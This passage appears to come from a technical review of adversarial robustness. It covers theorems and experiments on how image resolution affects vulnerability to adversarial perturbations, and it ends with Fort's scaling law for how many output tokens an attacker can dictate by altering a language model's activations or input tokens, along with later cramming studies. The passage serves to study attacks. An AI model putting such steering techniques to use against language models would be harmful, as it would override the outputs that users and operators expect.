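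Shafahi and colleagues also compared 56 by 56 digits with CIFAR-10, which has almost the same number of values per image. The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool. They attribute this partly to a lower limit on robustness for photographs, which vary in more complex ways than digits and so have a smaller U. Some of the gap must have come from the networks, since robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen greatly since then, at least for l-infinity attacks.

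### Classes that fill almost no volume

The main objection is that U may be too large for the guarantee to be useful at any realistic perturbation size. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so photographs occupy only a tiny part of the cube, which could make U very large.

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) shows that robustness also requires the images of at least one class to be concentrated in a tiny volume. If a classifier's error rate under l2 attacks of size ε is at most δ, then a share 1 − δ of that class's images must lie in a region whose volume is at most a constant times e^(−nε), where n is the number of dimensions. This is because robustly classified images lie at least ε inside the region with their label, and in many dimensions almost all of a region's volume is near its surface. For example, trimming 0.01 from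 the radius of a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions leaves 0.99^3072 of its volume, or about 4 parts in 10¹⁴.

Pal and colleagues call such classes concentrated. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prefer "localized", which avoids confusion with concentration of measure.

Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if each class is localized in a small region and these regions are far enough apart. Localization alone isn't enough, since two classes could occupy the same small region. The distance requirement is similar to the class separation that Yang and colleagues measured.

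One of their examples shows how the inevitability argument fails. Class 1 lies on a high-dimensional sphere within 0.1 radians of a point P, and its density rises so steeply towards P that the distances from P are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. Class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A flat cut at 0.1 radians separates the two classes. An attack of size 0.01 succeeds on almost none of class 2 and only on the class 1 images more than 0.09 radians from P. Those images make up a tenth of class 1 in any number of dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply because the density has no upper limit at P. If class 1 were spread evenly over the same region, nearly all of it would lie next to the boundary in high dimensions, and almost every attack on it would succeed.

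Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists in such cases, but they don't prove that training will find it. Their result is consistent with the earlier theorem, which remains correct for classes that are spread out.

Researchers can also estimate concentration from real data. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) considers every possible set of errors that contains at least a share α of the images, and looks for the one with the fewest images within ε of it. If a classifier gets at least α of the clean images wrong, its robust accuracy can't be higher than the share of images farther than ε from that set. According to Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, studies of this kind have used only small images, such as those in MNIST and CIFAR-10, so they don't show how the limit changes with resolution.

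### Measured class volumes

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how much of the cube real classes fill, using the vegetable seeds, food pictures and AI-generated pictures from their targeted attacks. For each class, they computed the smallest box that contains all its images and has its sides along the directions in which the images vary. They express the volume as e^(−λn), so a larger λ means a smaller volume.

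If γ is the MSE of the attacker's change, then ε² = nγ. For the guarantee to rise above zero, the attacker needs an MSE above roughly λ/π.

| Images | Average λ at 32 × 32 | MSE needed | Average λ at 96 × 96 | MSE needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 0.80 | 0.25 | 2.91 | 0.93 |
| Food | 0.82 | 0.26 | 2.27 | 0.72 |
| AI-generated pictures | 1.28 | 0.41 | 2.70 | 0.86 |

An MSE of 0.25 means changing each value by half the brightness range, and the largest possible MSE is 1. Real attacks on these kinds of images need an MSE of less than 0.001, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them.

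The volumes are rough estimates. A class usually has a few hundred original pictures and at most a few thousand, so the team made at least 30,000 versions of each class by flipping, cropping, filtering and compressing them. At 96 by 96 pixels an image has 27,648 values, so 30,000 related pictures barely cover all the directions, and the box may be much too thin in some of them. This could explain part of the rise in λ with resolution. But the box also contains empty corners, which make the volume too large. Correcting these errors probably wouldn't make the guarantee apply, because λ would have to be below about 0.0003 for the theorem to cover an MSE of 0.0001.

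Shafahi and colleagues anticipated a version of this problem, in which a class lies on a surface with no volume. They suggest first adding a little random noise to each pixel, which makes U finite. But with noise of up to 8/255 in either direction, U can still be as large as (255/16)ⁿ, and the guarantee would then begin only at an MSE of about 0.88.

### The extra cost of a chosen label

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the inevitability argument to targeted attacks. The difficulty is that the target's region may fill much less than half the cube, whereas concentration of measure is a statement about sets that fill at least half. They add the premise that every class's region has a volume of at least V₀, a number that doesn't shrink as n grows. The proof then goes roughly as follows:

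1. Extend the target's region by a distance ε₀ = √(ln(1/V₀)/π) in every direction. The extended region must fill at least half the cube. If it didn't, the points outside it would fill more than half, and the volume farther than ε₀ from those points would be smaller than e^(−πε₀²), which is V₀. The target's region lies in that remaining volume and would not fit.
2. Extend the region by a further distance ε. It already fills half the cube, so a volume of at most e^(−πε²) is still outside.
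3. Multiply by U, the highest density of the original class. At most a share U · e^(−πε²) of its images is out of the attacker's reach.

For all the other images, a change of length ε + ε₀ is enough to produce the chosen label. The extra distance ε₀ depends on the size of the target's region, not on the number of features n. At a fixed MSE, ε grows in proportion to √n, so ε₀ becomes negligible relative to ε as images get larger.

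In terms of MSE, the targeted guarantee is (1 + ε₀/ε)² times the untargeted one. The paper's final formula is looser, because it doubles the second term to give (1 + 2ε₀/ε)². With 15 equal regions and an untargeted MSE of 0.0001, ε₀ is 0.93 and the ratios are:

| Colour image | ε | Ratio by the paper's formula | Ratio by the proof itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 1.1 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| 400 × 400 | 6.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

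The number of classes has little effect because the result depends on its logarithm. For 1,000 equal regions and images of 224 by 224 pixels, the proof gives a ratio of 1.9.

These ratios compare two guaranteed distances, and the ratio between the actual distances can be larger. An image may be very close to one wrong class and far from another. The attacker then needs much less than the guaranteed distance to cause an error of any kind, but may need nearly all of it to cause a particular error.

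The premise about V₀ is also doubtful. A class that never comes first, like D in the toy classifier, has an empty region. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that an accurate classifier must give each class a fair share of the cube, but their own volume measurements count against this. If a class's images fill only e^(−λn) of the cube, a classifier can label them correctly with a region of about that size. The distance ε₀ would then be √(λn/π), which grows as fast as ε, and the extra perturbation needed to reach a chosen label would not vanish.

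### Attacks at four resolutions

Since the theory couldn't settle the question for real images, the team attacked trained networks. They shrank the pictures in the three collections to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. At each size they trained MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50 and a CLIP encoder with a small classifier on top. They prepared four versions of each design, using ordinary training, adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input, or denoising of the input. This made 192 networks, each trained and tested at a single resolution.

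For every network they measured the MSE at which 90% of untargeted attacks succeeded. These are the results for the most robust network in each case, in units of 0.0001:

| Images | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 | Fall from 64 to 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.67 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 15-fold |
| Food | 3.15 | 1.49 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 6-fold |
| AI-generated pictures | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.065 | 0.033 | 22-fold |

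Larger images needed a smaller change per pixel, but the total l2 length of the change rose from 2.9 to 4.6 for seeds, from 2.0 to 5.2 for food and from 0.93 to 1.25 for AI-generated pictures. Larger images would therefore be slightly harder to attack under a fixed l2 limit.

The most robust design was not the same at every resolution, so the table mixes the effect of image size with the effect of design. For seeds, it was EfficientNet at 64 pixels and ResNet-50 above that. With the adversarially trained ResNet-50 alone, the error needed for seeds falls about 6-fold instead of 15-fold. The size of the fall depends heavily on the network. For AI-generated pictures, it is 23-fold for adversarially trained EfficientNet and 340-fold for MobileNet. The direction of the trend is well supported. On food pictures, the error needed fell at every step up in resolution for all 16 combinations of design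 and defence, and on AI-generated pictures it was lower at 400 pixels than at 64 for all 16.

The attacks, which followed gradients for up to 5,000 steps, give only upper limits on the smallest successful change. If they came closer to the true minimum at some resolutions than at others, that would distort the trend. The most doubtful figure is for AI-generated pictures at 400 pixels, where the most robust network was a CLIP model with JPEG compression applied to its input. Compression can interfere with gradients, so a stronger attack might lower that figure considerably.

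Adversarial training may also have contributed to the trend. The team's training attacks took 200 steps with a step size of 0.01 at every resolution. If that step size is an l2 length, no training attack moved an image farther than 2, which is a much smaller change per pixel at 400 pixels than at 64. This can't explain the whole trend, because networks without adversarial training also became easier to fool.

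### Whether geometry explains the trend

If the l2 distance to the nearest error stayed the same at every image size, as in the bright-and-dark example, the MSE would be inversely proportional to the number of features, falling 39-fold from 64 to 400 pixels. If larger images only repeated the information in smaller ones, as in the enlarged digits, the MSE would not fall for a perfectly trained classifier. The measured falls of 6-fold to 22-fold lie between these two. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' first-order theory also predicts a constant l2 distance, but derives it from how networks are initialized, so the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

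Much of the fall in robustness at higher resolution seems to come from how networks use the images, rather than being forced by geometry. A classifier could average each 4-by-4 block of a 256-by-256-pixel picture and pass the result to the network trained at 64 by 64. Averaging never increases the MSE of a perturbation, so fooling this combined classifier takes at least as large an MSE as fooling the small network. For seeds, that would be about nine times the MSE that the best 256-pixel network withstood. However, the combined classifier would lose whatever accuracy the finer detail provides, and the published attacks may overstate the small network's robustness.

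Some theorems attribute the weakness to the network itself, even before training. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies the same kind of geometric argument to convolutional networks with random weights. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, the structure of real images or the networks.

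The targeted results only partly fit the theorem. For food, the ratio of targeted to untargeted MSE fell steadily, from 3.6 at 64 pixels to 2.6 at 400. For AI-generated pictures, it fell from 3.5 to 2.3 at 128 pixels, then rose to 3.9 at 400. The team attributes the rise to numerical fluctuations, since the changes there are extremely small, but the switch to a different design and defence could also explain it. The ratios for seeds and food were also larger than predicted. With equal regions and the measured untargeted errors, the paper's formula gives at most 2.0 for both at 400 pixels, but the measured ratios were 2.25 for seeds and 2.6 for food.

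### One perturbation for many images

Fort studied the role of dimension by counting how many outputs an attacker can choose at once. In these multi-attack experiments, Fort searched for a single perturbation that, when added to many images, makes an ImageNet network give each image its own chosen label. At 224 by 224 pixels, this worked for every image in batches of up to about 160. In larger batches, more images in total received their chosen labels, but some did not, probably because the search favoured the easier ones.

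Fort's simple model of randomly scattered labels applies here too. With C classes, a given perturbation produces all n chosen labels with probability 1/Cⁿ. If there are N regions within reach around each image, an attacker can expect to find a perturbation that works only if

N ≥ Cⁿ, or n ≤ log N / log C

With 160 images and 1,000 classes, N must be at least 10⁴⁸⁰. This figure depends on the model's assumption of randomness. A more modest explanation is that an image of this size has 150,528 values, so there is a lot of freedom to adjust 160 labels separately.

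The perturbations were large by the usual standards. Their l-infinity size shrank at higher resolutions but stayed well above 8/255, while their l2 length was about the same at every resolution. The attack could target more images together at higher resolutions, and fewer when it had to fool the average of several networks. Images of pure noise were as easy to attack as photographs, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on what the images show.

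### How many output tokens an attacker can fix

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first turns each input token into a list of d numbers, its activations. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, let the attacker add anything to the activations of the first a tokens, and measured how long a continuation the attacker could dictate. Both the context and the continuation consisted of random tokens. The longest continuation at 50% success, t, grew in proportion to a:

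t = κ · a

where κ is a constant for each model. If the attacker controls only a fraction f of the activations, or has to dictate continuations for n contexts with the same perturbation, the law becomes t = κ · f · a / n. Twelve combinations of a, f and n on one model all fell close to this line.

Fort derives κ by counting bits. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, one token's activations are 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits. Picking one output token from a vocabulary of 50,304 takes 15.6 bits. If every input bit controlled one output bit, a single token's activations could determine about 525 output tokens. The measured number is 24, so the attacker needs about 22 input bits per output bit. If this ratio were the same for all models, κ would be proportional to d.

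| Model | Activations per token (d) | Output tokens fixed (κ) | d/κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24 | 21 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36 | 21 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 24 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 43 | 48 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78 | 26 |

The last column, which Fort calls surprisingly constant, is fairly stable within the Pythia family, but its values for Pythia-1.4B and Phi-1 differ threefold even though the two models have the same d. The linear growth with a is therefore much better supported than the claim that d determines κ.

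An attacker who can only replace input tokens has far less control than one who can change activations. On Pythia-70M, the attacker needed to choose about eight input tokens to control one output token. Based on the bit count, replacing a token should be about 500 times weaker than changing its activations, and the measured factor was about 200.

Fort put no limit on the size of the perturbation, so none of this depends on epsilon. The law describes how much output an attacker can specify with a given number of inputs, but it doesn't describe how small the changes to those inputs can be.

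### Later tests of the activation law

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) later tested nearly the same thing as a way of compressing text. They placed a list of activations in front of a model and adjusted it until the model reproduced a given text. With a single list, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced up to 1,568 tokens at 99% accuracy. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 512 tokens with one list and 7,168 with 16 lists, a 14-fold increase that supports the nearly linear growth in Fort's law.

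Their results also confirm that d isn't the only factor. Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1.4B both have 2,048 activations per token, but they reached 316 and 139 tokens respectively on random words, which a model can't guess from context. Pythia-2.8B did worse than the smaller Pythia-1.4B, as it had in Fort's experiments.

An accuracy of 99% can be misleading, because Kuratov and colleagues gave the model the correct preceding tokens at each step. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) found that the remaining errors tend to fall on the first two tokens. When the model writes on its own, it continues from the wrong beginning and fails to reproduce the rest. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues therefore lengthened the text one token at a time and required perfect reproduction at every stage. Llama-3.1-8B still reproduced 1,438 tokens on average, so an attacker with this kind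 of access can dictate long passages exactly.

Tarasov and colleagues also cut models down to their first few layers and found that the number of tokens rose with both d and the number of layers kept. Fort's bit count has no term for depth. The measured numbers also depend on the search method. When Tarasov and colleagues restricted the search to 256 adjustable directions, the average for one model, SmolLM2-1.7B, rose from 335 to 957 tokens.
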